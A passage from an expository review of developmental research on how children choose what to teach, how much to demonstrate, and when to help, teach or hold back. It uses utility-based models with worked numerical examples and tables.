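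A child could also give each toy points for difficulty and points for fun and teach the toy with the higher total. In the model, however, fun matters more when the friend is likely to fail. Raising the reward from 5 to 10 adds 2 to the gain from teaching a hard toy but only 0.5 to the gain from teaching an easy one. The model therefore predicts that 88% of children will teach the more fun toy when both toys are hard, and 62% when both are easy. Children who add up points would favour it equally in both cases. Comparing these two conditions would test the model more severely than showing that difficulty and fun each have some effect.

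Another alternative comes from the work on younger children, who may see help as making success possible and ignore the effort it saves. For teaching, this means keeping only the first part of the formula, (1 − p) × reward. The three toys in the first table would then have gains of 0.5, 2 and 4, the same order as before, so children who care only about success would also teach the harder toy and the more fun toy.

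Adding buttons makes a toy both slower to work out and easier to give up on, so a child who chooses to teach the toy with more buttons could be trying to save a friend effort or to help the friend succeed. Suppose that only one combination of buttons makes a toy work. Three buttons allow seven combinations, so a friend who tries them in random order without repeating any will need four attempts on average. Five buttons allow 31 combinations and require 16 attempts on average. A friend who gives up after ten attempts will always work out the three-button toy but will work out the five-button toy only about a third of the time. To separate the two motives, an experimenter could assure the child that the friend will keep trying until each toy works. A child who still chose to teach the slower toy would be saving the friend effort.

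### What children know about the cost of exploring

To use anything like the gain formula, a child has to understand that finding something out can take effort, and that the amount of effort differs from one person to another. *In Pursuit of Knowledge* (Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) tested this with 144 four- and five-year-olds. Children met a strong puppet that lifted a box easily and a weak one that managed it only on the third try. The experimenter then showed the child a rubber duck under a second box and asked each puppet whether it would like to lift that box to see what was there.

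In the first experiment, both puppets said "no thanks", and the experimenter asked each child which puppet already knew what was under the box. Of 48 children, 36 chose the strong puppet. This makes sense if they considered how much effort each puppet would need to look. The strong puppet could have looked easily, so its refusal suggests that it had nothing to learn, while the weak puppet might have refused because the box was heavy.

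Bayesian reasoning can be used to infer what people know as well as what they want. Suppose that exactly one of two puppets, one strong and one weak, knows what is in a box, and that neither lifts the box to look. Looking is worth 3 to a puppet that does not know and 0 to one that does, and the effort of lifting the box subtracts 1 for the strong puppet and 4 for the weak one. If an observer initially thinks either puppet is equally likely to be the one that knows, and assumes a sensitivity of 1, they should end up 82% confident that it is the strong one.

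In the second experiment, both puppets lifted the box, and children had to say which one really wanted to know. This time, 32 of 48 chose the weak puppet, which had worked harder to find out.

Children might instead have assumed that strong puppets know more and that weak ones are therefore more curious. To check, the researchers put each question to another 24 children without offering the puppets the second box. Sixteen said that the strong puppet knew, a rate not reliably lower than in the first experiment. Ten said that the weak puppet wanted to know, a reliably lower rate than in the second. The evidence that the offer affected children's answers is therefore stronger for wanting than for knowing when the two ages are combined, but the results are less clear when they are separated.

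| Age | Chose the strong puppet as the one that knew | Same question, no chance to look | Chose the weak puppet as the one that wanted to know | Same question, no chance to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 of 24 | 10 of 12 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 12 |
| Five | 17 of 24 | 6 of 12 | 16 of 24 | 8 of 12 |

Once they had seen the puppets choose, four-year-olds changed their answers about wanting but hardly changed their answers about knowing, while five-year-olds did the reverse. Aboody and colleagues warn that groups of 12 are too small to establish an age difference, and the same caution applies to conclusions about either age alone. In an unplanned analysis of all four sets of answers together, they calculated that the data were about 20 times more likely if children reasoned about costs than if they followed a rule linking strength to knowledge.

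Figuring out a toy with several buttons takes a different kind of effort from lifting a box. Aboody and colleagues tested only physical effort, and they note that children may need to know a lot about puzzles before they can tell which ones are difficult. The children in the teaching study were mostly older and had just explored the toys themselves, which would have helped them judge difficulty. The box experiments also drew attention to how hard lifting was, so they don't show whether children consider effort unprompted.

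It helps a teacher to infer what a learner already knows, because that affects how much the learner gains from a lesson. A friend who already knows how the hard toy works gains nothing from being taught about it. If the friend passes up an easy chance to explore a toy, the friend may already know how it works, and the child may do better to teach the other toy.

### The same choice from the learner's side

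Learners often have to choose between exploring and relying on someone who knows more. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with a computer game in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*. The player had to reach a treasure chest, which a coloured barrier might block. To get through, the player needed an amulet from a wizard of the same colour, but only one wizard of each colour had it. On each turn, the player could take a step or watch another character take one. In most versions, the other characters knew which wizard to visit, but the player didn't know which chest those characters were heading for.

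In the model, the player compares the number of steps needed to search alone with the expected total of turns and steps if the player watches first. Suppose that searching alone would take 12 steps, and that there is a 50% chance the other character is heading for the right wizard. If so, the player will watch for two turns and then take five steps, a total of seven. If not, the player will watch for three turns and still have 12 steps to go, a total of 15. The expected total for watching is 11, which is less than 12, so the player should watch. After every turn, the player updates these probabilities and compares again.

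Across four experiments, the model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at between 0.90 and 0.95. Ying and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the model, including one that kept the reasoning about the other character's goals and knowledge but left out the cost of watching. In the simplest experiment, that version's predictions correlated with people's choices at only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for the full model. Much of the gap came from three maps where the player started close to the wizards. People hardly watched there because they could easily check for themselves, but the reduced model predicted that they would keep watching.

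A teacher would make the equivalent mistake by explaining whatever the learner doesn't know, including things they could quickly find out themselves. Children who preferred to teach the harder toy were avoiding this mistake, or at least acted as though they were. Removing one part of the teaching model at a time would also be a good test of it, because this would show whether effort and the risk of failure each improve its predictions.

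Outside an experiment, a friend who hasn't been taught how a toy works can often watch someone else play with it. Watching makes the friend more likely to figure out the toy, and to do so sooner, so a lesson helps less. Children who expect their friend to have company should worry less about leaving the hard toy untaught.

### Whose costs and rewards count

The calculation so far includes only the learner's utility, but the choice also depends on the caring weight and the helper's own cost. Suppose teaching the hard toy costs the child 2 more than teaching the easy one because it takes longer to explain. The friend gains 2.5 more from being taught the hard toy (3 rather than 0.5), which exceeds the extra cost of 2, so a child with a caring weight of 1 should still teach it. With a caring weight of 0.5, the friend's extra gain counts for only 1.25, so the child should teach the easy toy. A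 child who chooses the easy toy may still fully understand the friend's difficulty with the hard one.

Learning from instruction may also take more effort when the toy is hard. The example set this effort at 1 for both toys, but a long explanation takes more patience to follow. If the effort were above 3.5, the gain from teaching the hard toy would fall below the 0.5 for the easy one. A young child may also explain badly, and then the lesson might not work. If instruction on the hard toy had only a 60% chance of working, the same as exploration, the gain from teaching it would fall to 1, which is the effort saved. *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping* similarly notes that a child who wants to inform someone may give direct help instead if speaking is difficult.

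Helpers may also consider their own rewards. Bridgers and colleagues found that, depending on the context, children could weigh their own utility instead of the learner's when deciding what to teach. This flexibility suggests that children do not have a fixed attraction to hard or exciting toys, but it also means that a choice that would suit the learner does not always show concern for the learner. Looking capable can be another reward. *Look, I can do it!* (2018), by Mika Asaba and Gweon, is about young children who pass up chances to teach so that they can show off their own skills.

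A child might also judge a toy's difficulty by remembering how hard it had been to work out. This shortcut would be reasonable when the friend has similar ability, but it would go wrong when the child had been taught and the friend had not. Bridgers and colleagues tested for this by including difficulties that the children had not experienced themselves. Children took these into account too, so memories of their own struggles cannot fully explain what they chose to teach.

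Anthropologists have applied similar reasoning to whole cultures. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* presents the hypothesis that people should teach only skills that are difficult to learn and important for success in their culture, conditions that resemble the difficulty and reward of the toys. Another hypothesis in the paper is that teachers are likely to be parents or other relatives, because teaching takes time and effort. In the helper's formula, this would correspond to a large caring weight. Children's choices between two toys do not establish either hypothesis.

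### When effort is part of the reward

Two of the older children did the opposite of what the model predicts. They chose to teach the easier toy and leave the harder one to the friend. When the experimenters asked why, the children said they wanted the friend to have the chance to figure out a challenging problem.

With the earlier numbers, the model cannot explain this just by treating the effort of exploring as a pleasure. If exploring adds as much value as it previously subtracted, the gain from teaching the hard toy falls from 3 to −1 and the gain from teaching the easy toy falls from 0.5 to −1.5. The friend would then be better off without a lesson on either toy, but a child who has to teach one should still pick the hard toy, because the friend is more likely to fail at it and miss the reward.

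Leaving the hard toy for the friend to work out also makes sense only if the child has some confidence that the friend will succeed. If success is certain with both toys, the gains from teaching become −3 for the hard toy and −2 for the easy one, so the child should teach the easy toy. Alternatively, the friend might dislike the effort but take great satisfaction in solving the problem. This would reverse the original choice only if solving the hard toy gave the friend about 4.2 more satisfaction than solving the easy one, which is almost as much as the 5 that the friend gets from playing with it. If the struggle also helped the friend with later tasks, the child would have a further reason not to teach the hard toy.

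Two children's explanations are only an anecdote, but other research confirms that children sometimes seek out effort. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) found that four- and five-year-olds went to unnecessary effort to fetch and search for things when they were playing, but acted efficiently when they had a practical goal. A hard toy may therefore be a burden to a friend who just wants to see the lights, but not to one who wants to play with it. Past success may also matter. *Children seek further challenges when they succeed on difficult tasks* (Brown Daily Herald, 2026) reports that children aged five to seven considered how well they had done on hard tasks when deciding whether to attempt another, while doing well on easy tasks gave them little encouragement. Both studies are about effort that children choose for themselves, and a child who enjoys a challenge may not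 assume that a friend would too.

Discussing the two children, Gweon told Stanford University that "we cannot fully explain yet" when people see the cost of learning as a negative and when they see it as a positive. Aboody and colleagues suggest a distinction that could help, between information people enjoy finding out and information they need for some other purpose. To test whether children understand this distinction, an experimenter could tell some children that the friend loves puzzles and others that the friend only wants to see the toy light up. If children do understand it, more of the first group should leave the hard toy for the friend to discover.

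## When do children show a result, and when do they explain how it works?

A child who has chosen a toy to help with still has to decide how much to show. If a friend is curious about a toy that lights up, the child can switch on the lights, or go through the parts one by one so that the friend learns which ones matter. Going through the parts takes more time for both of them, so it is worthwhile only if the friend wants or needs the extra information.

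### Showing Elmo the lights or teaching him the toy

Gweon, Chu and Schulz (2014), in *To give a fish or to teach how to fish?*, gave 48 children aged four to six a toy with two blocks, two mats and two light boxes. The blue block turned on a red light and the yellow block turned on a green one. The mats looked different, but each block turned on the same light on either mat. One mat was beside the child's seat. The other was about six feet away, and the child had to go round or climb onto a table to reach it.

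After the children had played with the toy, the experimenter brought out an Elmo puppet who knew nothing about it. She told half the children that Elmo wanted to see red and green lights, and asked them to show him. She told the other half that he wanted to learn how the toy worked, and asked them to teach him.

A child can produce both lights using only the near mat, but Elmo would then not know whether the far mat changes the colours. To show whether it does, the child has to demonstrate at least three of the four combinations of block and mat, which means using the far mat. For example, if the blue block gives red on both mats and the yellow block gives green on one of them, Elmo can see that the block, not the mat, determines the colour.

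| Average per child, unless stated | Asked to show the lights | Asked to teach how the toy works |
|---|---|---|
| Times the child put a block on a mat | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| On the near mat | 3.75 | 6.37 |
| On the far mat | 1.42 | 4.88 |
| Trips between the mats | 1.29 | 3.25 |
| Children whose demonstration settled how the toy works | 16.6% | 54.2% |

All these differences were reliable except the one for the near mat. The two groups had made about the same number of trips during their own play (2.0 and 2.2), so the children who taught were not just more energetic.

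In the helper's formula, going to the far mat is worth the effort only if Elmo wants to understand the toy and the child's caring weight is large enough. Some children who gave Elmo an incomplete lesson may therefore have known what he needed but not cared enough to go to the far mat.

### Did the children simply do more?

Gweon and colleagues note that there were only four combinations to show, so a child who thought "how the toy works" was a complicated question might have tried everything and given a complete demonstration by accident. They consider this unlikely because the children could have stacked the blocks or slid them around, but used them on the far mat, where it was informative. The children also did this early. The researchers scored each child's first four actions from 0 to 3 for how much they revealed about the toy, and the average was 1.58 for children who taught and 0.67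 for children who showed the lights.

The early scores show that children who taught were willing to cross the room from the start. They don't show that these children had worked out which combinations Elmo needed to see, because a child who picked one of the four combinations at random each time would average about 1.6 on this scale.

Another analysis also leaves this doubt unresolved. Of the 24 children who taught Elmo, 11 had got at least one question about the toy wrong, and they used the blocks about as often as the 13 who had answered everything correctly (11.0 times versus 11.5). Gweon and colleagues conclude that confusion did not cause the extra activity. However, a child who does not know that the mats are interchangeable can hardly be crossing the room to demonstrate it. It seems more likely that some of these children were just trying everything.

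Better evidence comes from an experiment in which every child gave the same amount of information. In *Controlling the message*, Rhodes and colleagues (2015) asked 64 children to choose exactly two blocks to demonstrate on a toy. Some pairs suggested that every block made the toy work, and another suggested that only red ones did. Of the 32 children who had to teach the truth, 20 chose a truthful pair and six chose a misleading one. Of the 32 who had to deceive, 18 chose a misleading pair and seven chose a truthful one. Most children therefore chose what to show according to what they wanted the learner to believe.

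Gweon and Schulz (2019), in *From Exploration to Instruction*, varied the learner's ability as well as the learner's goal, with 98 children aged four to six. Children gave more informative demonstrations, and put more effort into them, when the learner had ordinary intelligence than when the learner was exceptionally clever. When the learner wanted or needed less, the children did less than they had while exploring the toy themselves, so they weren't just repeating what they had discovered. Doing everything possible in response to the word "teach" wouldn't explain why they did less for a clever learner. They might have been following a simple rule that clever people need less explanation, but a utility calculation would give a similar result, because a clever learner is more likely to work out the rest.

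### Fixing the cause of a failure

In *How can I help?*, Bridgers, Altman and Gweon (2017) tested 52 two- and three-year-olds with three musical toys that looked identical, one of which was broken. A woman failed to get music from one toy while the other two lay on a tray, too far from the first for a child to reach both places at once. Nobody told the children what kind of help would work.

When her toy was broken, 19 of 26 children went first to the tray. When she had pressed the wrong button, 19 of 26 went first to the toy she was using. A general preference for new toys, or for whatever toy an adult has just handled, cannot explain both results.

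The children with the broken toy also kept their help short. Those who went to the tray drew the woman's attention to a yellow button, and none of them then showed her that the red button did nothing. This is the right amount of help for someone who just wants music. But these children may never have thought to show her the red button. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask them to help a woman who wanted to learn how the toys work.

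When the woman had pressed the wrong button, every toy had the same two-in-three chance of playing music once the child turned it over, but using the woman's own toy would teach her more. If it plays, she learns that she had pressed the wrong button. If a different toy plays, both the toy and the button have changed, so she can't tell which change made the difference. The blocks and mats raise the same problem. Bridgers and colleagues leave open whether the children reasoned this way or found it natural to continue with the toy in front of her.

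In a secondary result, all 25 children whose help was visible on camera responded successfully when the woman had pressed the wrong button, compared with 19 of 26 when the toy was broken. The paper describes these rates as not differing, but it also gives a p-value of 0.01, which normally indicates a reliable difference. Much of the gap comes from the scoring. When she had pressed the wrong button, showing her the yellow button on any toy counted as success, but when the toy was broken, only a new toy could count. The result therefore doesn't show that toddlers find correcting a person easier than replacing a toy.

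### Leaving out what the learner can infer

A good explanation can be short if the learner can fill in the rest. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz (2014), in *Children consider prior knowledge and the cost of information*, point out that a child who has learned what a cup is does not need anyone to identify every other cup. The same researchers developed this idea with larger groups in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching* (2018).

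Each toy had 20 identical buttons, only three of which played music. In the teaching experiment, 80 children aged four to six explored four of these toys. Elmo either watched the child explore three of them or arrived after the child had finished. The child then had to show him how the remaining toy worked, without using words.

Most buttons on toys do something. An Elmo who knows nothing about these toys and sees three buttons play music will probably assume that all 20 do, so he needs to see the 17 silent ones as well. An Elmo who has already watched three such toys can guess that the other buttons are silent. The gain from pressing them has the same form as the gain from teaching a toy:

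gain = (1 − p) × reward − cost of the extra presses

Here p is the learner's chance of guessing correctly about the buttons he hasn't seen. Suppose being right about them is worth 4 to Elmo, and we subtract 1.7 for the extra presses. If p is 0.1, the gain is 3.6 − 1.7 = 1.9, so the child should press every button. If p is 0.9, the gain is 0.4 − 1.7 = −1.3, so the child should stop at three.

| Age | Pressed all 20 buttons when Elmo had watched | Pressed all 20 when Elmo had not | Average presses when Elmo had watched | Average presses when he had not |
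|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five and six | 25% | 70% | 9.6 | 16.55 |
| Four | 40% | 40% | 10.1 | 12.25 |

The older children adjusted their demonstrations to what Elmo had seen, but the four-year-olds did not. The four-year-olds still seem to have understood the task, because 33 of the 40 gave either a short lesson, pressing exactly the three working buttons, or a long one, pressing all 20.

A related experiment with 184 children aged four to seven gave a similar result. The children watched one puppet demonstrate only the working buttons and another demonstrate all 20, and then said which they would rather learn from. When the learners in the demonstration already knew that few buttons worked, 62% of the children chose the puppet that showed only the working ones, compared with 38% when the learners did not know. Four-year-olds again showed no reliable difference, although many of them had trouble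 following the procedure.

Gweon and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whose time and effort the children were considering. A child who presses three buttons instead of 20 saves effort for both Elmo and themselves, and a child who picks the quick teacher may just be impatient. An experimenter could separate these motives by letting children choose a short or a long video for Elmo to watch while the children play elsewhere, so that the longer video would take up only Elmo's time.

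Learners can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. In other experiments, when a teacher showed preschoolers one function of a toy, they concluded that it had no others. Five- and six-year-olds nevertheless expected Elmo to be misled when he saw only three buttons. Gweon and colleagues explain that the functions in the other experiments were hidden and unlike one another, so the children had nothing to generalise from, whereas a learner who sees 20 identical buttons may assume that they all work.

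### When children start to adjust what they tell people

*Children's Selective Teaching and Informing* (Qiu, Park and colleagues, 2024) combined 28 studies with 2,716 children aged two to seven. On average, children shared information more when it was more helpful to the listener. The difference was 0.58 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider medium-sized. Children aged four to seven showed this difference, but two- and three-year-olds did not. Children were also more informative when asked to teach than when asked in another way.

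Four-year-olds failed the task with Elmo but succeed in some others, and even two-year-olds helped with the musical toy. The difference may be that, to decide how many buttons to show Elmo, a child has to keep track of what he has seen and imagine what he will conclude from it. The two-year-olds only had to work out whether the toy or the button was at fault. They could do that without knowing what the woman believed, or by assuming just that she didn't know how the toys worked.

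Research on how children understand other minds supports this explanation. In *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which children who understood false beliefs better also chose better evidence for a learner, even after accounting for age. In one experiment, children who got feedback for six weeks on the evidence they chose improved in their understanding of other people's beliefs, while a comparison group did not. Practice at teaching may therefore help children understand learners, as well as the other way round.

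### The objection that children learn teaching from their culture

Gweon, Bridgers and their colleagues recruited children mostly at American museums, and these children had probably seen a lot of formal teaching. In *The cultural evolution of teaching*, Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) argue that children learn to teach by watching others teach and by being taught, rather than inheriting an instinct for it. They think children build the skill from general abilities, such as attention, self-control and learning from errors.

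As evidence, they describe children in rural Vanuatu who taught a game mainly by getting the learner to join in and by giving short commands. Children there commonly explained in words only from age nine, compared with about five in industrialised societies. Schooling also seems to matter within a country. *Children's teaching* (Moll, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study of three- to seven-year-olds from American, Westernised Chinese and traditional Chinese preschools. Children from the first two groups explained more in words, and responded more to the learner's particular mistakes, than those from traditional Chinese preschools.

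A utility theorist can accept all of this, because the model concerns what a child's choice responds to, and children could have learned that response. Brandl and colleagues themselves use a definition of teaching in which the teacher helps someone learn at some cost, or at least without an immediate benefit. Qiu and Moll (2022) object that definitions which ignore the teacher's intentions cover too much, unless they bring those intentions back in through phrases such as "guided instruction". Costs and rewards also vary from place to place. Where children can join in adults' work every day, they will pick up many skills without a lesson, so explaining adds little.

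Some evidence from foragers fits this reply. Brandl and colleagues report that hunter-gatherers often teach in ways that take little effort, but use more demanding methods for social norms and complex skills. Lew-Levy and colleagues (2022) found in *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill* that every teacher they observed among the BaYaka of Central Africa used demanding methods more than easy ones when teaching spear hunting. What people lose by sharing knowledge may also explain who receives it. According to *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, deep-sea fishermen in Hawaii before European contact told only close family where the good fishing grounds were.

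The reply is too easy to make, though, if researchers decide what the drawbacks of teaching were after seeing how people teach. A fairer test would be to repeat the experiment with the blocks and mats in Vanuatu. The demonstration needs no words, so a preference for commands over explanations should matter less. If children there also cross the room mainly for a learner who wants to understand the toy, they weigh the drawbacks in the same way, even though they teach differently.

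Children sometimes teach people who already know the lesson, which is harder for the model to explain. Brandl and colleagues describe American three- to six-year-olds who could say which of two puppets knew a game but were no more likely to teach the one that didn't. In another study, children of the same ages preferred to give information to someone who had just said they already had it, though the learner gains nothing from this. The children may have enjoyed showing what they knew, but then they weren't guided by the learner's utility. The results combined by Qiu, Park and colleagues show that children usually do better than this, but not that they always consider what a learner stands to gain.

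Brandl and colleagues also cite a study of American children aged three and a half to five and a half. In that study, general self-control and attention predicted teaching skill better than understanding other minds did. This suggests another reason why four-year-olds did not adjust their lessons for Elmo. They may have known what he had seen but failed to use that knowledge while also keeping track of 20 buttons.

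The strongest prediction of the cultural account is that children who never experienced teaching would teach in only a rudimentary way, if at all. Nobody can ethically run that experiment, and Brandl and colleagues accept that their case needs more definitive evidence. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* reports two- and three-year-olds teaching infants in some of its recordings. This shows that children can teach without formal schooling, but adults had been teaching those children too, so it doesn't test the prediction.

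### The objection that teaching is a relationship

In *How Young Children Learn from Others* (Moll, 2020), the developmental psychologist Henrike Moll argues that teaching is a joint undertaking in which both people know they are working together to increase the learner's knowledge. She thinks many accounts of teaching get this relationship wrong, and she criticises theories in which the teacher supplies evidence and the learner draws conclusions from it. Those theories are about how children learn from adults, but her objection also applies to models in which a helper selects evidence for a learner.

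The main experiment in *The Transformative Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* (Moll, 2017) used a light object stuck in a narrow tube, which a child could retrieve by pouring in water. Almost no four-year-olds solved this without a hint. Moll then showed some of them a video of a puppet using water to free a ball. When the experimenter introduced the video with "I want to show you something" and ended by saying that water can be used as a tool, 69% of children solved the problem in one experiment and 75% in another. Far fewer solved it when the experimenter and child seemed to come across the video by chance and the experimenter said only that the puppet was using water to get the ball out.

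Moll concludes that children learn more when they recognise that someone is teaching them. A utility theorist could reply that the two groups heard different sentences, and only "water can be used as a tool" states the general lesson. Being addressed is also informative, because an adult who stops to show a child a video has presumably chosen it for a reason. The models that Bass and colleagues describe already assume that learners think about why a teacher chose an example. An experimenter could separate these explanations by saying the general sentence directly to some children and letting others overhear it.

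Moll also found that four-year-olds who had learned a general fact and a specific fact about an animal mostly taught the general one. For example, they would tell a class that giraffes have black tongues rather than that some particular giraffes were rubbing their necks. She takes this to show that children understand what teaching is for. The finding fits the utility account equally well, since a learner can apply a general fact to every giraffe.

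The two views differ more clearly over commitment. Suppose a child agrees to teach Elmo and then finds that reaching the far mat is harder than expected. Under the helper's formula, the child should stop as soon as the remaining effort outweighs the remaining benefit, whether or not there was an agreement. If teaching is a joint activity, the agreement gives the child a further reason to continue, and Elmo can fairly complain if the child quits. Researchers could compare children who have agreed to teach with children who have not, keeping the effort and Elmo's needs the same. If the children who had agreed persisted longer, the model would need an extra term that penalizes letting a partner down.

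## When is it best to do the task, to teach, or to let someone struggle?

In the teaching experiments, the learner had one toy to enjoy or understand, and nobody told the children whether the learner would need to use it again. In daily life, the best kind of help often depends on whether the learner will face the same task again. A father who ties his daughter's shoes saves two minutes this morning, but her shoes will need tying again tomorrow, and on some days he won't be there.

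*Computational Principles of Caregiving* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) defines caring actions as those that maximise a person's utility later, when that person has to act alone. *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) describes a version with two periods. A caregiver and a learner interact in the first, and the learner is alone in the second. A caregiver who considers only the first period may do everything for the learner and leave them unable to manage later. The best possible care under this definition is usually too hard to compute, so the definition gives caregivers a goal but not a method for reaching it.

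People do seem to consider the second period. *Preparing a learner for an independent future* (Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that participants accepted less immediate efficiency to improve a learner's knowledge, but only when the knowledge would be useful later.

### When parents take over

The published model closest to a three-way comparison leaves out teaching. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled a parent who watches a child struggle with a task and decides, second by second, whether to wait or take over. Taking over is certain to complete the task. Waiting takes time and may frustrate the child, but a child who succeeds alone also gains skill and confidence, so that outcome has a higher value in the model.

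The parent doesn't know how likely the child is to succeed and revises an estimate after each failed attempt. Suppose the parent starts as if they had already seen one success and one failure, which gives an estimate of 1/2. One failure lowers it to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/4. Because the estimate can only fall while the child keeps failing, the best policy reduces to a simple rule. The parent should wait as long as

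estimated chance of success × (value of the child succeeding alone − value of taking over) ≥ cost of one more attempt

If the child's own success is worth 10, taking over is worth 5 and each attempt subtracts 1.5, the parent should wait as long as they estimate at least a 30% chance that the next attempt will succeed. This parent will take over after two failures, or after four if they start as if they had already seen two successes and one failure.

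Shachnai and colleagues compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on hockey gear at a children's museum. The job had 11 steps, such as fastening a strap on a shin guard. Half the parents had read a note saying that dressing builds life skills, and the other half that it would help the child engage with the museum. Parents took over more often when a step was harder, when they thought their child less capable and when they had not read about life skills. The difficulty of a step had no reliable effect on parents who thought their child very capable.

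The result for the note is the most secure, because the researchers assigned the notes at random. Parents rated their child's ability only after the dressing was over, so a parent may have given a lower rating because they had just fastened most of the straps themselves. Fitting the model to the data also required raising the value of a child's own success from 1 to 21 for parents who had read about life skills. One short note is unlikely to have changed parents' values that much, so the model is more believable about the direction of the effects than about their size.

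Gopnik and colleagues report that data from more than 400 American parents also support the model, but that parents often misjudge their child's ability and the rewards of letting the child try. A parent can therefore follow the rule and still take over too soon.

### Three options in one calculation

The parents at the museum could have explained a step to their child, but the model has no such option, and the researchers counted only the steps that parents completed for the child. The model in *Children consider others’ expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach* has instruction and exploration but not direct help. The three-way comparison below is therefore a reconstruction from published parts, with invented numbers, and nobody has tested it on children. It values each option as follows:

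value = chance of success × value of the task − learner's cost − helper's cost + n × expected value of a later encounter

Here n is the number of future encounters, when the learner will face the same kind of task without help. Suppose the task is worth 10 today, and each future encounter is worth 8 to a learner who has the skill and 2 to one who doesn't. Direct help always works, costs the helper 1 and teaches the learner nothing. Instruction works 90% of the time and costs the learner 3 and the helper 4. If the helper holds back, the learner succeeds 60% of the time, at a cost of 6. A learner who succeeds through instruction or alone keeps the skill.

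| Option | Value today | Value of each later encounter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct help | 10 − 1 = 9 | 2 | 9 + 2n |
| Instruction | 0.9 × 10 − 3 − 4 = 2 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 | 2 + 7.4n |
| Holding back | 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 | 5.6n |

Direct help is best if the task will come up again at most once. With one future encounter, it scores 11, against 9.4 for instruction and 5.6 for holding back. Instruction is best if the task will come up at least twice more. It starts 7 behind direct help but gains 5.4 on it with each encounter, so the two break even at about 1.3 encounters.

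Holding back is never the best option with these numbers, because a learner left alone puts in more effort than one who is taught and is less likely to gain the skill. But holding back beats direct help when there are three or more encounters. A helper who can do a task but can't explain it may therefore do better to let the learner try alone than to do it for them.

The helper can use the average number of times the learner will face the task again, without knowing the exact number, because each total rises by a fixed amount with each encounter. If the learner is equally likely to face the task four more times or never again, the helper should act as if n were 2 and teach.

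The father should include in n only the mornings when his daughter will have to tie her shoes without him. If he will always be there to tie them, n is zero and he should just do it. This sounds wrong for a parent, but it is sensible for a plumber, because most customers would rather call again than learn to fit a tap.

### What changes the answer

A learner who works something out alone may also get a better idea of how to approach similar problems. Suppose this adds 4 to the value of each later encounter if the learner succeeds. After holding back, each encounter is then worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 on average, for a total of 8n. Holding back is best from four encounters onwards, although at four it is only slightly better than instruction (32 against 31.6).

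Between four and nine encounters, holding back is narrowly the best choice for the two people together, but only because it saves the helper the effort of teaching. If we ignore that effort, instruction is worth 6 + 7.4n to the learner and holding back is worth 8n. The learner is therefore better off with a lesson if there are fewer than ten encounters, and the two options are equal at ten.

The table below changes one input at a time and gives the numbers of future encounters for which each option is best.

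| Change to the example | Direct help | Instruction | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1 | 2 or more | Never |
| Discovery adds 4 to each later encounter | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 or more |
| Teaching costs the helper 10, not 4 | 0–2 | 3 or more | Never |
| The skill makes a later encounter worth 4, not 8 | 0–3 | 4 or more | Never |
| The learner has a 90% chance alone, not 60% | 0–1 | Never | 2 or more |
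| Exploring costs the learner nothing | 0 | 3 or more | 1–2 |
| The helper's caring weight is 0.25, not 1 | 0–1 | 6 or more | 2–5 |

The best choice depends heavily on how likely the learner is to succeed alone. If that chance is 60%, holding back is never best, but at 90% it takes the place of teaching in every case. Parents who underestimate their children will therefore teach or take over when they should wait.

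If exploring is no burden to the learner, perhaps because they enjoy it, holding back is best when they will face the task again only once or twice, but not when they will face it more often. Enjoyment makes the current attempt more pleasant but no more likely to succeed, and lacking the skill matters more the more often the learner will need it.

The last row shows why it is hard to judge a helper by their choice. A helper with a caring weight of 0.25 holds back when the learner has between two and five future encounters, because teaching takes effort and holding back doesn't. To an observer, this looks the same as a good teacher's patience. To tell them apart, the observer would need to know how much effort teaching would have taken, or see what the helper did when teaching was easy.

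Helpers can also change their minds, as the parents in the museum could, by letting the learner try first and teaching only if the attempt fails. The learner succeeds alone 60% of the time, which is worth 10 + 8n, and gets a lesson worth 2 + 7.4n the other 40% of the time. Subtracting 6 for the attempt leaves 0.8 + 7.76n. This beats immediate instruction from four encounters onwards, even if discovery has no special benefit, because the learner gets two chances to acquire the skill. The plan works less well if failure leaves the learner too discouraged to follow a lesson. The calculation also leaves out any loss of motivation from being helped.

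### Do children prepare for later tasks?

To choose among the options this way, a child would need to understand that a skill is worth more when someone will need it later. Serko, Leonard and Ruggeri (2025), in *Children Strategically Decide What to Practice*, tested whether children understand this for themselves. Children played an easy game and a hard one, then chose one to practise before a test that could win them stickers. The test would use the easy game, the hard game or one picked at random.

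In the first experiment, 31 adults and 115 children aged four to eight guessed what partly covered pictures showed. In the second, 75 four- and five-year-olds built towers from ordinary or oddly shaped blocks.

| Game in the test | Children aged 4–8 who practised the hard picture game | Adults who did so | Children aged 4–5 who practised with the hard blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39% | 26% | 20% |
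| Hard | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| Picked at random | 68% | 81% | 68% |

If a test is equally likely to be on the easy game or the hard one, it makes sense to practise the hard game because there is more room to improve. Suppose practice would add two correct answers in the easy game and six in the hard one. Practising the hard game would then add three correct answers on average, while practising the easy one would add one.

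The youngest children found this difficult. In the picture game, four-year-olds made the more useful choice in 55% of rounds and five-year-olds in 53%, both close to guessing, while six-year-olds did so in 66%. Four- and five-year-olds did better with the blocks, but their preference for the hard ones before a random test just missed statistical significance. One four-year-old who chose the hard blocks before a random test explained that she wanted "to be well prepared". Serko and colleagues excluded 36 other children from the block experiment, 13 of them for failing questions about the rules.

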